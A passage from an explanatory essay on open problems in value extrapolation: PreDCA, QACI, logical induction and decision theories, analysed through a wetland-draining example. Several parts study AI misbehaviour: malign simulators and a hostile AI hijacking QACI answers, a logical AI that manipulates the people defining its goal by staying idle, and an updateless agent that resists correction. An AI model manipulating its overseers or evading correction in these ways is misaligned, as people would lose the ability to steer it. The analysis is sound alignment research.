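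An honest hypothesis then no longer needs the long description of where one camera is that makes simulation hypotheses look better by comparison. Kosoy told Filan that the malign prior is a failure of agreement, because the AI and its makers see the same world but only the AI concludes that it is in a simulation. She conjectured that agents of the new kind in the same universe must come to agree, which would rule out such failures, and she hoped a future theorem would show this. She also thought some ordinary agents might discover physicalism by themselves, in which case designers might not need to build it in.

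Kosoy's alignment scheme PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance, uses this framework to find the right person to serve.

1. *Precursor detection.* The AI looks for agents who could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. The woman who switched it on is one. So are her cat, which could have bitten through the power cable, and any aliens who could have invaded Earth.
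2. *Classification.* The AI narrows the candidates down to its user, for instance by requiring that the user's actions affect it very quickly.
3. *Assistance.* The AI infers the user's utility function as it was before the AI existed, so that it has nothing to gain by manipulating her afterwards.

To infer the utility function, the AI asks how unlikely it is that a random policy would do as well as the user's. For a utility function U with a shortest description of K(U) bits, the rule is

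P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

This breaks the tie between a person's reward function R and its opposite, −R. If only one random policy in a million scores as well as Ann's on R, the division multiplies R's weight by a million. Nearly every random policy scores at least as well as hers on −R, so −R gains almost nothing. The rule can separate R from −R because it assumes people are good at getting what they want, one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said the AI would need. A commenter pointed out a possible flaw in the rule, which is that the function "do exactly what Ann's brain does" might score best with enough recorded actions, despite being very complicated, because almost no random policy satisfies it.

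Kosoy's main defense against simulators is to have the AI identify the user by how closely an agent is linked to it. The AI will reject any simulation that doesn't reproduce everything it sees, so the simulation must include the user and the AI responding to each other. The simulated user is then linked to the AI as closely as the real one would be. If a simulator arranges to be linked just as closely, the AI finds two users and discards the hypothesis. A critic replied that the simulator could alter details the AI was unsure about, such as processes in the user's brain. Kosoy thought the user would still be linked closely enough to count despite small delays, but was more worried about a simulation so coarse that the user no longer registered as an agent.

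Kosoy was also concerned that the definition of a precursor might have conceptual gaps, and she had no concrete plan for a good enough classifier. Once the AI was confident about who its user was, it would defer to that user only as far as the inferred utility function required. The framework also lets the AI value running computations but never preventing them. This is a problem for learning human values, because people clearly want to prevent some processes, such as suffering. Every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting a strange philosophical claim.

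The research programme was still active in 2026. Kosoy looked for people to mentor in February 2025 and took applications again in January 2026. She now calls this kind of scheme PSI, and believes it would make a full superintelligence easier to align than a restricted one. The defence against simulators still needs the theorem she hoped for and a working classifier.

### Asking one person on one day

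The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, takes a different approach to finding the right person. Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal illustrates it with a user called Cindy. A program sends Cindy one gigabyte of random data, called the question. She spends a day at her computer and sends back a file, called the answer. The AI begins to pursue a goal only after that, and it must maximize the utility function that Cindy's answer *would* have contained if the gigabyte had instead asked her what the utility function should be.

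Cindy doesn't have to solve ethics in a day, because her hypothetical answer may be a formula that depends on what she would say to a further question. This lets her pass her notes to another version of herself, who can pass them on again. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* accordingly lists the scheme as a possible implementation of coherent extrapolated volition. The day is over before the AI starts, so the AI can't manipulate the real Cindy.

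The random data are there to identify Cindy. No other gigabyte in the world should be the same, so the AI can locate the file and, through it, the person who answered. This seems a good way to distinguish her from everybody else on Earth, but it does little to distinguish her from a simulation. A program that picks out the real Cindy has to include all eight billion bits of the file, and so does a malign one that picks out a simulated Cindy, so the data lengthen both equally. A critic suggested that aliens somewhere could be faking the scenario for every possible file. Leake was not confident that the scheme could stop them, but thought a cryptographic signature might help. The same critic worried that somebody in one of the hypothetical days might build a hostile AI, which would realize where it was and write its own goal into the answer. Leake could only hope that this would never happen,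 and doubted that having a thousand Cindys check one another would help, since the hostile AI could manipulate them too.

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson express the scheme in mathematics and believe they have filled in most of the critical details. One difficulty is defining exactly what it means for a file to be at a place in the physical world. If the definition is faulty, the AI could replace the wrong thing when it imagines a different question.

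QACI also needs an AI that will pursue any formula it is given, and commenters objected that nobody knew how to build one. In 2026 developers still can't specify the goals of the neural networks they train that exactly. Even if they could, and the definition led to the real Cindy, the AI would have to guess the result of a calculation far too long to run. Leake expects it to start by avoiding damage that Cindy would probably dislike, and to improve its guesses as it learns more about her, but acknowledges that its early guesses might not be good.

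## Logical uncertainty: estimating what idealized humans would conclude

Suppose an AI has located the right people, no simulator has interfered, and the definition of their idealized reflection is exact. The AI must still estimate what they would conclude about the wetland, because working it out would take more computing power than it will ever have. Standard probability theory doesn't help with this estimate.

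### Why probability theory assumes the answer is known

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. A very complicated machine inside determines which output chute a ball will come out of. An observer who doesn't know which machine is in the box can assign a probability to each output chute. If she then gets the machine's complete plans, she may still be unable to work out where the ball will come out, but standard probability theory assumes that she can. It treats every reasoner as *logically omniscient*, meaning that they know every logical consequence of their beliefs.

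This assumption follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply the rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then in formal logic any true statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, or just as sure that it is false if it is false. She can't give it a probability of 10%, although that is the sensible answer for somebody who hasn't computed the digit.

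The wetland verdict has the same status, because in Christiano's formalization it follows from the model of the person and the definition of the environment. An AI that knew both and obeyed the rule would already be certain of the verdict. A real AI that gives a 10% or 20% probability to people treasuring the wetland is breaking the rules of probability, and those rules don't determine which number is better.

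I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950. Relaxing the rule to cover only implications the reasoner has already proved leaves her with no guidance about what to believe before she finds a proof. The usual argument for obeying the rules, that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, doesn't help either. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can win such bets against anybody who hasn't, so only an omniscient reasoner would be safe.

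### How logical induction works

Garrabrant and his colleagues weaken this betting test so that beliefs pass if no bookmaker with *limited computing power* can make unlimited profits from them. The procedure runs in steps, which they call days.

1. A theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements each day. On day *n*, for example, the list might contain everything it can prove in at most *n* characters.
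2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each statement. The share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a probability of 30%.
3. Traders see the prices and buy or sell shares. Each trader is a program that has a limited time to choose its trades, although the limit grows from day to day. (It must finish in a time polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ steps.)
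4. Nobody knows yet what most shares are worth. A trader's holdings therefore have a range of possible values, one for each way of calling statements true or false that fits the theorems on the list.
5. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit.

The prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader exploits them.

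A trader can improve the prices without understanding the statements. If a share in "P" costs less than a share in "not not P", the trader can buy the first and sell the second. The two shares must have the same value in the end, so it will make a profit, and it can keep doing this forever unless the two prices converge.

Some statements are about the market itself, such as "this statement costs less than 50 cents today". At 49 cents it is true and worth $1, and at 50 cents it is false and worthless. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at or above it, the market could not settle on a price. Traders' orders must therefore change continuously with prices, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between.

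This makes it possible to calculate the prices. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one big trader, limiting how much each member can lose. It then searches for prices at which the big trader can gain almost nothing. Every efficient trader eventually joins the collection, so if any of them could exploit the market, the big trader could too. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, states the theorem that for any theorem prover, there is a computable sequence of beliefs that meets the criterion.

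### What the prices learn, and when

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but this takes longer as the inputs get larger. If shares in the statement about input *n* were often cheap on day *n*, a trader could profit by repeatedly buying them and waiting for the proofs. The price on day *n* must therefore approach $1 as *n* grows, even if the program takes a trillion days to run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results to start trusting the rest.

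Where there is no such pattern, the prices reflect frequencies. If no efficient method can predict very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The prices also become consistent with logical relations between statements. If exactly one of three statements is true, their prices add up to about $1 long before anybody knows which.

An estimator is *calibrated* if about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 80% are true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can be hard to judge from a track record. In one of the paper's examples, statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the statements in a block are true if some very distant digit of π is even, and all are false if it is odd. Someone who can't compute the digit should give each statement a probability of 50%, but after a block of a billion true statements, their record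 will look very badly calibrated.

For sequences like this, the guarantee depends on feedback. The average error approaches zero if, before the next prediction is due, an efficient program can work out whether the earlier statements were true.

All these guarantees are about the long run. One could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still satisfy the criterion, because nobody can make unlimited profits from one bad day. There also can't be a general formula for how long the prices of provable statements take to become accurate. Anyone with such a formula could use it to decide whether any given statement is provable, which no computer can do. Garrabrant and his colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

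A similar complaint came up before they published, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess the institute's recent papers. One paper was about *inductive coherence*, a weaker predecessor of logical induction. A reviewer objected that a system could miss some patterns and still be safe if it was suitably uncertain about them. But a system with the long-run guarantee might be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it. The reviewer wanted to know whether a *fixed* system behaves reasonably.

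Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that this was worth studying, but expected machine-learning researchers to make progress on it without the institute's help. He defended the simple models as a way to fill basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, and was pessimistic about making highly capable AI safe without that understanding. That may be a good reason to do the research, but it doesn't answer the objection for an AI that has to decide about the wetland this year.

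### Verdicts that nobody will check

The guarantee about average errors does not ensure an accurate estimate of the verdict of a ten-thousand-year reflection, because a theorem prover could probably confirm that verdict only by doing the equivalent of running the whole reflection. A trader that detected a mistake in the price could buy shares, but they would not pay out until long after the AI had to act.

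The AI can check its predictions of what people conclude after an afternoon or a month, and perhaps of what simulated people conclude after a few years. Its skill at those predictions then has to carry over to what idealized humans would conclude after much longer reflection. Mathematicians rely on a similar carryover when they have hunches about open conjectures. But they have tested their hunches only against statements that somebody managed to prove or refute, and these tend to have fairly short proofs, so it is hard to say how good their hunches would be about a statement whose shortest proof is far too long to write down.

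Suppose an AI asks groups of people about thousands of places like the wetland. Each group deliberates for 1, 10 or 100 days. The AI predicts, with perfect calibration, how often they will decide that they treasure the place. The share that do rises by 2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in deliberation time. The AI can think of two rules that fit these results. Either people have heard all the important arguments after 100 days and their opinions settle, or the trend continues.

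| Length of deliberation | Share observed | If opinions settle | If the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 days | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 100 days | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 6 years | not checked | 14% | 16.7% |
| 10,000 years | not checked | 14% | 23% |

With the usual payoffs of 10 and −50 and a 14% chance that people would treasure the wetland, the AI expects 0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 50 = 1.6 from draining it, and does so. With a 23% chance, it expects −3.8 and leaves the wetland alone. If it considers the two rules equally likely, the chance is 18.5% and it leaves the wetland alone, but if it favours the first rule by three to one, the chance is about 16% and it drains the wetland. The AI can't tell from its perfect record which rule to favour, so that depends on its prior, as the choice between models A and B did.

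Checking longer deliberations would help. The decision changes when the chance passes one in six, which the rising trend reaches after about six years. If the AI could observe six-year deliberations and found the share was still 14%, it would have some reason to drain the wetland without checking the remaining 9,994 years. But it would be assuming that no argument discovered in year 3,000 would change everybody's mind.

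The verdicts may also be related, like the statements in a block. Suppose that after thinking for long enough, people's opinions about wetlands like this one all depend on whether an ecosystem matters for its own sake. The answer to that question would then largely settle the verdicts on a thousand wetlands. If the AI got it wrong, its mistakes would not average out, and it might drain all thousand wetlands before anybody discovered the error.

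### Simulating people or theorizing about them

An AI can estimate what people would conclude in broadly two ways. It can run a version of the reflection that needs less computation, with simplified people or less time, and treat the result as a sample of what the full reflection would produce. Or it can reason about the outcome without running anything, as an economist may predict that a price will rise without simulating every shopper.

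With simulation, the AI doesn't need to know in advance which considerations will matter, because the simulated people may come up with an argument it would never have thought of. But simplified people may drift away from the real ones. If each simulated year brings a one in a thousand chance that the simulation permanently departs from what the real people would have thought, it has a 90% chance of still being faithful after a century, but only 37% after a thousand years and less than 0.01% after ten thousand. Tests of up to a century would make this simulation look quite good, because most of the drift would happen later.

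This calculation assumes that nothing corrects the errors. If reflection tends to bring people to the same conclusions wherever they start, a simulation could make many mistakes and still reach the right conclusions. Defenders of value extrapolation often hope for such convergence. The AI could test for it by starting many simulations from slightly different points and checking whether they reach the same conclusions, although a fault in the simplified model they share might lead them all to the same wrong one. Very detailed simulated people might be able to suffer, in which case the AI could do serious harm just by investigating what people value.

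Using theory, the AI can estimate the result of any length of reflection with little computation. It might notice, for example, that people who learn more about animals usually become more concerned about them, and conclude that idealized people would be very concerned. Or it might try to solve the moral question itself and assume that people who thought long enough would find the same answer. If they wouldn't, the AI will have replaced their values with its own opinion, with no simulation of those people to reveal the error.

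Soares and Fallenstein discuss a closely related difficulty in reasoning about smarter agents. An AI can't check in advance everything that a smarter successor would do, because it would then already be as smart as the successor, so it must reason about the successor abstractly. In formal logic, it can't do this by arguing that its own reasoning is sound, that the successor reasons in a similar way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too, because a system that accepts this kind of argument becomes inconsistent. Logical inductors partly avoid the problem, since they learn to trust their own future beliefs more than their present ones. But this result covers only an inductor's own future beliefs, so it doesn't show that an AI can predict what people would believe after ten thousand years.

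Abstract reasoning may also show that people would reach a conclusion without showing which one. One can be confident that a good player will solve a sudoku without knowing what number goes in the middle square. Similarly, the AI might have excellent reasons to think that people would eventually settle whether ecosystems matter, but no good reason to expect one answer over the other.

The AI can use each method to check the other. It can test its theories against short simulations, and use theory to work out which details a simulation can safely leave out. If the two methods predict different outcomes for a long reflection, the AI should be less confident about the verdict. Agreement is some evidence that the verdict is right, but weaker evidence than it seems if the AI built both methods from the same ideas about people.

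### Acting and computing in the meantime

Even with a poor estimate, the AI can work out how much a better one would be worth. With a 14% chance that people would treasure the wetland, draining it now has an expected value of 1.6. If the AI could learn the verdict first, it would drain the wetland in the 86% of cases where people didn't mind and leave it alone otherwise, for an expected value of 8.6. Knowing the verdict is therefore worth 7, and the AI should wait for it if the delay and the computing would lose less value than that. If the AI leaves the wetland alone this year, it can still build a city there next year, but turning a city back into a wetland is much harder.

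The AI needs no special rule about caution to get this result. It only has to expect to learn something. It can't learn the real verdict, but suppose it considers the two rules in the table equally likely, and a longer deliberation would show which is correct. Without that deliberation, it would leave the wetland alone, which is worth 0. The deliberation has a 50% chance of showing that opinions settle, in which case the AI would drain the wetland for an expected 1.6. The deliberation is therefore worth only 0.8, and if running it would lose more value than that, the AI should stop investigating and leave the wetland alone.

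An overconfident AI will also undervalue further thought. If it puts the chance at 1% instead of 14%, it expects 9.4 from draining the wetland and 9.9 from learning the verdict first, so it will give up at most 0.5 to find out. Designers might therefore prefer a fixed rule, such as a ban on irreversible actions until the estimate meets some standard, but inaction can be irreversible too. If the AI withholds a new medicine while it thinks, some patients will die, and it is still trying to find out whether that is worse than losing a wetland.

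Logical induction doesn't determine how much the AI should compute or which questions it should work on. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to make their algorithm concentrate on a particular question. They speculate that another program could allocate the computing power, using a partly trained logical inductor to judge which facts are related and sometimes training it further. That program would have to guess how much an extra hour of computing would improve the estimate, and in general no formula can give an upper limit on how long the inductor will take to become accurate.

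The AI is also uncertain how bad it would be to use resources on finding the verdict. If its decision affects a billion wetlands, knowing the verdict is a billion times more valuable than if it affects one. That might justify the huge use of resources that one of Christiano's commenters feared, but it depends partly on what people would think of losing those resources. The AI therefore needs an estimate of people's values to decide how many resources to use in estimating them.

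An AI may not need a very good estimate at first. Keeping people alive, preserving what can't be replaced and learning more about the world would be sensible under nearly any plausible verdict. An AI could do these things well while its estimate of the ultimate goal was still poor, much as a person can save money before deciding what to spend it on. But acquiring resources is also useful under nearly any verdict, and an AI that pursued them without restraint could leave people with very little. Its restraint depends on its estimate of what people would object to and on its decision rule. These calculations have also treated the verdict as fixed whatever the AI does. An AI with a different decision theory might reject that assumption if the idealized people can predict its choices.

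## Decision theory: how a flawed choice rule can persist

Bostrom feared that an AI with a bad enough decision theory might see no reason to replace it. People disagree most about which rule is right when somebody predicts what the AI will do or runs a copy of it. An AI that extrapolates human values could be in such a situation, because the idealized people it models may think about the AI before they reach their verdict.

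### Newcomb's problem and the copy

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* compares the theories on Newcomb's problem. An alien called Omega predicts people's choices and has never been wrong. It offers a player two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B. Omega has put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted she would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted she would take both. Omega has already gone by the time she chooses.

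If she is a causal reasoner, she treats the contents of box B as fixed. Let q be the probability that it is full. She expects q × $1,000,000 from taking box B alone and $1,000 more from taking both, so she takes both, whatever q is.

An evidential reasoner treats her choice as evidence of what Omega predicted. If she thinks Omega is right 99% of the time, she expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking box B alone and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 from taking both. She therefore takes box B alone, and would still do so if she thought Omega was right only 51% of the time.

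A logical reasoner also takes only box B. She assumes Omega worked out what her decision procedure would output, so its prediction matches her choice. She therefore compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy has the same structure. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider two identical programs that can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and cares only about its own payoff:

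| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| AI defects | 3 | 1 |

A causal AI assumes that its copy cooperates with some fixed probability p. It expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. An evidential or logical AI cooperates with its copy, and each gets 2. An evidential AI still cooperates if the other program makes the same choice only 90% of the time, because it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

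Many decision theorists think the causal answer is right in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce imagines a causal reasoner, Rachel, whose friend Irene refused the $1,000 and is now rich. Rachel admits that she would like to be the type of person who refuses. But the psychologist who made the prediction knew she wasn't, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She envies Irene's options, but still thinks she was right to take the $1,000.

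Arbital answers that Rachel's calculation gets the facts wrong. Suppose two thirds of players take one box, and she uses that figure for q. She then expects about $667,667 from taking both boxes, but people who take both get $1,000. She could reply that this estimate was only a step towards comparing two actions, and that the comparison was correct. Neither side can settle this by observation, because nobody can see what would have happened if Rachel had chosen differently.

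### Where evidential and logical reasoners disagree

Arbital's next example is a parasite that makes infected people fonder of cats. A vet has certified that a particular cat is free of it. Stroking the cat is still some evidence that a person is already infected, so an evidential reasoner may decline to stroke it, even though declining doesn't make her any healthier. Philosophers call this "managing the news". Some defenders of evidential decision theory answer that a reasoner who knows her own inclinations well enough has already accounted for the bad news before she chooses, so stroking the cat gives her no further evidence of infection.

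In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a selfish driver finds a hitchhiker dying in the desert and offers him a lift for $1,000, payable in town. The driver can tell from the hitchhiker's face whether he will pay. Once the hitchhiker is in town, paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good, so causal and evidential reasoners would both keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert. A logical reasoner pays, because the driver's prediction depended on what the reasoner's decision procedure would do in town.

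| | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | box B | box B |
| Copy | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Cat | stroke it | leave it | stroke it |
| Hitchhiker, in town | keep the money | keep the money | pay |

In Christiano's formula, E[U(w) | do(a)], the three theories give different accounts of the probability of a world *w*:

- Evidential: the probability of *w*, given the news that the AI does *a*.
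- Causal: the probability of *w* if something changed the AI's action to *a* and left alone everything the action does not cause.
- Logical: the probability of *w*, given that the AI's algorithm outputs *a* wherever anybody runs or predicts it.

Updateless theories make a further change. The AI uses the probabilities it had before seeing anything to choose the best *policy*, a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation. It then follows that plan rather than choosing the best action given what it has seen. Usually the best policy is to learn from observations in the ordinary way, but it can differ when what the AI would do after one observation affects what happens after another. This family includes updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, and the theory defended in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

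### What a causal AI would turn itself into

A causal AI can often predict that its decision rule will lead to a worse outcome later. Suppose developers are about to copy it and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it rewrites itself now to cooperate with its copy, the developers will copy the new code, and each program will get a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Because the rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, even a causal reasoner would choose it.

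Soares and Fallenstein then suppose that the AI misses this chance and gets another only after the developers have copied it. Each program now treats the other's choice as independent of its own, so it calculates that rewriting itself would lose it a point without changing the other's choice. Neither program rewrites itself, and each gets 1 point. The AI's preferences have not changed, but it would choose to cooperate before the copying and to defect afterwards.

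Logical decision theorists call the agent that a causal AI would build "Son-of-CDT". Suppose the AI first becomes able to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and expects to meet Omega at 9. If Omega scans it at 8, the new code will affect the scan, so the AI designs its successor to take only box B, and the successor gets $1,000,000. If Omega scanned it at 6, the AI thinks at 7 that it can't affect the prediction, so it designs its successor to take both boxes. Omega could predict this from the 6 a.m. scan, so box B is empty and the successor gets $1,000.

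According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, Son-of-CDT acts as if it controls things that are logically linked to its choice only if they are also physical effects of its creation. Suppose somebody copied the AI at 6 a.m. and took the copy to a distant planet, where it rewrote itself in the same way. Son-of-CDT would still defect against the copy, because the AI's own rewriting at 7 a.m. had no effect on it. Any further agents Son-of-CDT builds will use the same cutoff time, so the flaw is reflectively stable, as Bostrom feared. Soares and Fallenstein point out that Son-of-CDT would also give in to a blackmailer who had studied the AI's original code.

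This description assumes that other agents respond only to what the successor does. If a causal AI expected someone to give a fortune to agents that always pick the alphabetically first option, it would turn itself into such an agent.

### Refusing any offer below $9.99

In 2018 Michael Cohen challenged Yudkowsky to explain why this was dangerous. Cohen agreed with him about most other aspects of alignment, but was more than 99% sure that an otherwise aligned superintelligence would save humanity even if it started with causal decision theory. He expected it to replace that theory and trusted it to choose the replacement. If he was right, researchers could skip decision theory and work on other problems, such as how to specify goals about the outside world.

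Yudkowsky answered with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10. The other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. A causal responder will accept one cent because it is better than nothing. A logical responder considers that the proposer may have predicted its answer, so its willingness to refuse a low offer can lead the proposer to offer more.

Suppose a causal AI has to make an offer to a logical agent, and each can predict the other.

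1. The logical agent considers a policy of refusing anything below $9.99.
2. It predicts that a causal proposer who knows about this policy will offer $9.99 and keep one cent, so it adopts the policy.
3. The causal AI finds that lower offers get it nothing, and offers $9.99.

The causal AI might try to escape by building a successor that never offers more than $5. But it thinks the logical agent's policy is already fixed, so a stubborn successor would get nothing and a compliant one would get a cent per game. It therefore builds the compliant one. The logical agent predicted this, so it had no reason to ask for less. Over a thousand such games, the logical agent would get $9,990 and the causal AI's successor would get $10.

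Cohen asked whether an AI that could modify itself freely could work all this out and make itself unexploitable before any rivals existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the AI sees no connection it can control between its own computation and the conclusion that a logical agent reaches by simulating that computation. Having more time therefore doesn't help.

### How well the replies work

Cohen replied that "Son-of-CDT" was poorly defined. It couldn't mean every agent created after a causal decision theorist existed, because at least one human causal decision theorist had already existed, so the term would include every future AI. He asked whether a logical agent would also exploit a *logical* AI whose human creator had a causal ancestor. The successor a causal AI builds also depends on the opponents it expects. If logical agents would treat some kind of successor fairly, the causal AI will build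 that kind.

Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as causal decision theory itself, and that causal agents should generally arrive at it. The 7 a.m. example supports him to some extent, since it gives a fairly clear rule. But the same rule also supports Cohen, because if a logical agent sets its demand by examining the successor after 7, the demand is a physical effect of how the AI wrote the successor. The AI can gain by making the successor stubborn, so it will.

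Yudkowsky's argument therefore needs an opponent whose demand does not depend on the successor's actual code. The opponent might have reasoned about the original causal AI, or might deliberately ignore stubborn code because it expects the AI to give up on stubbornness. Such opponents are possible, but a logical agent would get nothing if it ignored the code of a successor that really was stubborn. On this point, Cohen's argument is stronger unless the opponent bargains without first looking at the code, in which case Yudkowsky's is.

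Another participant, Linda Linsefors, asked how the opponent would know the successor's history. The successor could pretend that it had always been a logical agent, or at least leave the opponent unsure. Suppose the opponent can't distinguish Son-of-CDT, which would give up $9.99, from an agent that never gives up more than $5. The opponent can get $5 from either by demanding $5, so demanding $9.99 is better only if the chance that it faces Son-of-CDT is above about 50%. Even a poor disguise could therefore work. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the successor would have to destroy every record of how it came to exist, and an opponent able to simulate the early history of AI might not need records.

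Cohen's last reply was that the first superintelligence would be able to stop anyone from building a serious challenger. He argued that people would not count the outcome as a success unless the superintelligence could do this, and that once it could, a better decision theory would add nothing. He admitted that relying on this argument would concede much of Yudkowsky's case.

The argument is still strong for opponents on Earth, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that already exists in another part of the universe, which might meet ours much later or might have been simulating it all along. The loss would still differ from most failures in value extrapolation, because an AI that bargained badly with aliens would be pursuing the right values with fewer resources. How much this matters depends on how much of the future such bargains would decide, which nobody knows.

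Yudkowsky thought the first powerful AI should carry out a limited task that stops the next one from destroying the world. He thought an AI using causal decision theory could plausibly do this if it considered only things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent in every field, and could not freely modify itself. He considered causal decision theory unsuitable for ambitious projects such as coherent extrapolated volition, but also thought nobody should try those with a first AI.

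His claim about the limited task is well supported, since an AI designing batteries has no reason to bargain with logical agents. His claim about extrapolated volition is plausible, because an AI that manages the whole future on humanity's behalf can't avoid distant agents by ignoring them. But that claim also depends on many of those agents being able and willing to exploit the AI, which the $9.99 example doesn't show.

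Yudkowsky wanted designers to understand logical decision theory even when building a limited AI, because it would show them what to keep an AI that uses causal decision theory from thinking about. He compared this to programming, where he would trust someone who chose a simple sorting algorithm because it was easy to debug, but only if that person also understood the more complicated one.

### Steering the people whose verdict counts

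Logical decision theory has its own disadvantage in value extrapolation. An AI using causal decision theory or Son-of-CDT will take the verdict of Christiano's modelled people as given, but one using logical decision theory may try to influence that verdict, as one of his commenters feared.

Suppose the modelled people simulate the AI before they write its goal. If they see it working hard to cure diseases, they write an ambitious goal, and it will score 60 out of 100. If they see it doing nothing, they decide that an ambitious goal would be pointless and write a modest one, and it will score 100 whatever it does. An AI that does nothing under the ambitious goal scores 0.

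| | Ambitious goal | Modest goal |
|---|---|---|
| AI works | 60 | 100 |
| AI does nothing | 0 | 100 |

A causal AI chooses to work, because working scores higher if the goal is ambitious and no lower if it is modest. A logical AI compares the two cases that can occur. If it works, people write the ambitious goal and it scores 60, and if it does nothing, they write the modest one and it scores 100. So it does nothing, and diseases go uncured. An evidential AI that didn't yet know the verdict would also do nothing, since that would be evidence that its goal is the modest one.

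One of Christiano's defenders proposed keeping the modelled people ignorant of the AI's behaviour, which would break the link. This is hard to do because they know that a powerful AI will act on their answer, and a careful person would consider what it was likely to do with each possible answer. Even without running a simulation, she could foresee that it would do nothing.

Another difficulty arises if the people output a single number for the AI to make large, as Christiano preferred. No action physically changes a number already fixed by a mathematical definition, so an AI that uses causal decision theory would have no reason to prefer one action to another. The AI can raise the number only if its definition includes a calculation of what the AI does and how good the results are. Christiano's preferred version therefore relies on non-causal influence.

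The defender accepted this and said the AI should raise the number by improving the world it measures, without influencing the people who are writing the definition. Another participant answered that this was only a safety rule, which those people might drop once they understood enough. They might want to try several definitions and see how the AI would respond to each, as programmers test software before releasing it.

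The people could also protect themselves by refusing to lower their standards. If they would write the ambitious goal even for an AI that did nothing, doing nothing would score 0, and a logical AI would choose to work. But they would have to recognize the manipulation and be firmer than the AI, and blackmailers exploit the same sort of contest of commitments. The objection doesn't refute every form of indirect normativity, but a designer who chooses a logical rule to protect the AI from exploitation needs some other way to stop the AI from manipulating the verdict.

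### Paying for worlds that don't exist

Updateless agents can also give up real gains for gains in merely possible worlds. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a post from July 2025, gives an example in which Omega tosses a coin. After tails, it offers the agent $10. After heads, it pays $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 after tails. Before the toss, a policy of refusing has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 = $500, and a policy of accepting has an expected value of ½ × $10 = $5. An updateless agent therefore refuses the $10, even when it knows that the coin has landed tails and that it will never receive the $1,000.

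An agent that expected the offer before the toss would want to commit to refusing, so this looks sensible. But an updateless agent honours every commitment it would have wanted to make based on its prior, including commitments to worlds that its designers already knew were not real when they switched it on. The post calls these payments a tax and compares the danger to the malign universal prior. It also discusses what should happen if Omega keeps demanding another $10 over the same coin toss, since a strictly updateless agent could go on paying forever.

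This could affect value extrapolation in the wetland example. The AI's prior favours model A, on which people don't mind losing the wetland, over model B, on which they treasure it, by 1,024 to 1. Suppose the AI later learns for certain that B is true. An AI that updates will leave the wetland alone. But suppose also that in the worlds where A is true, somebody would give the AI a benefit worth 1 if it was an agent that would drain the wetland even in a B world. Judged from the prior, draining in B worlds is worth (1,024 × 1 − 50) / 1,025, or about 0.95, so the updateless AI drains the wetland even though it knows people treasure it.

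The post concludes that such an agent's prior never stops influencing it and that the agent is in a sense not corrigible, meaning that people could not reliably correct it. Accepting updateless decision theory themselves wouldn't help people much, because they would also need nearly the same prior as the AI. According to the post, agents that commit themselves so early probably wouldn't outcompete others, but it would be an alignment failure if one did.

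It proposes that an AI should keep updating at least until it knows more than its designers. Until then, the designers could prevent it from modifying itself, or build it not to want to, for instance by giving it a prior that makes it wary of self-modification or by making it trust only them to change its code. It could become updateless later, starting from what it then believes. This would avoid the wetland disaster if the AI learned that B was true before it committed, but somebody would have to decide when it should commit.

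The post says there are essentially no Newcomb-like problems in the real world. That may be nearly true for people, although Arbital counts voting and reading faces as Newcomb-like. The claim is less convincing for an AI, whose programmers may predict it well because they know how it works. Anyone who steals its code can do the same.

### Theories that nobody has finished

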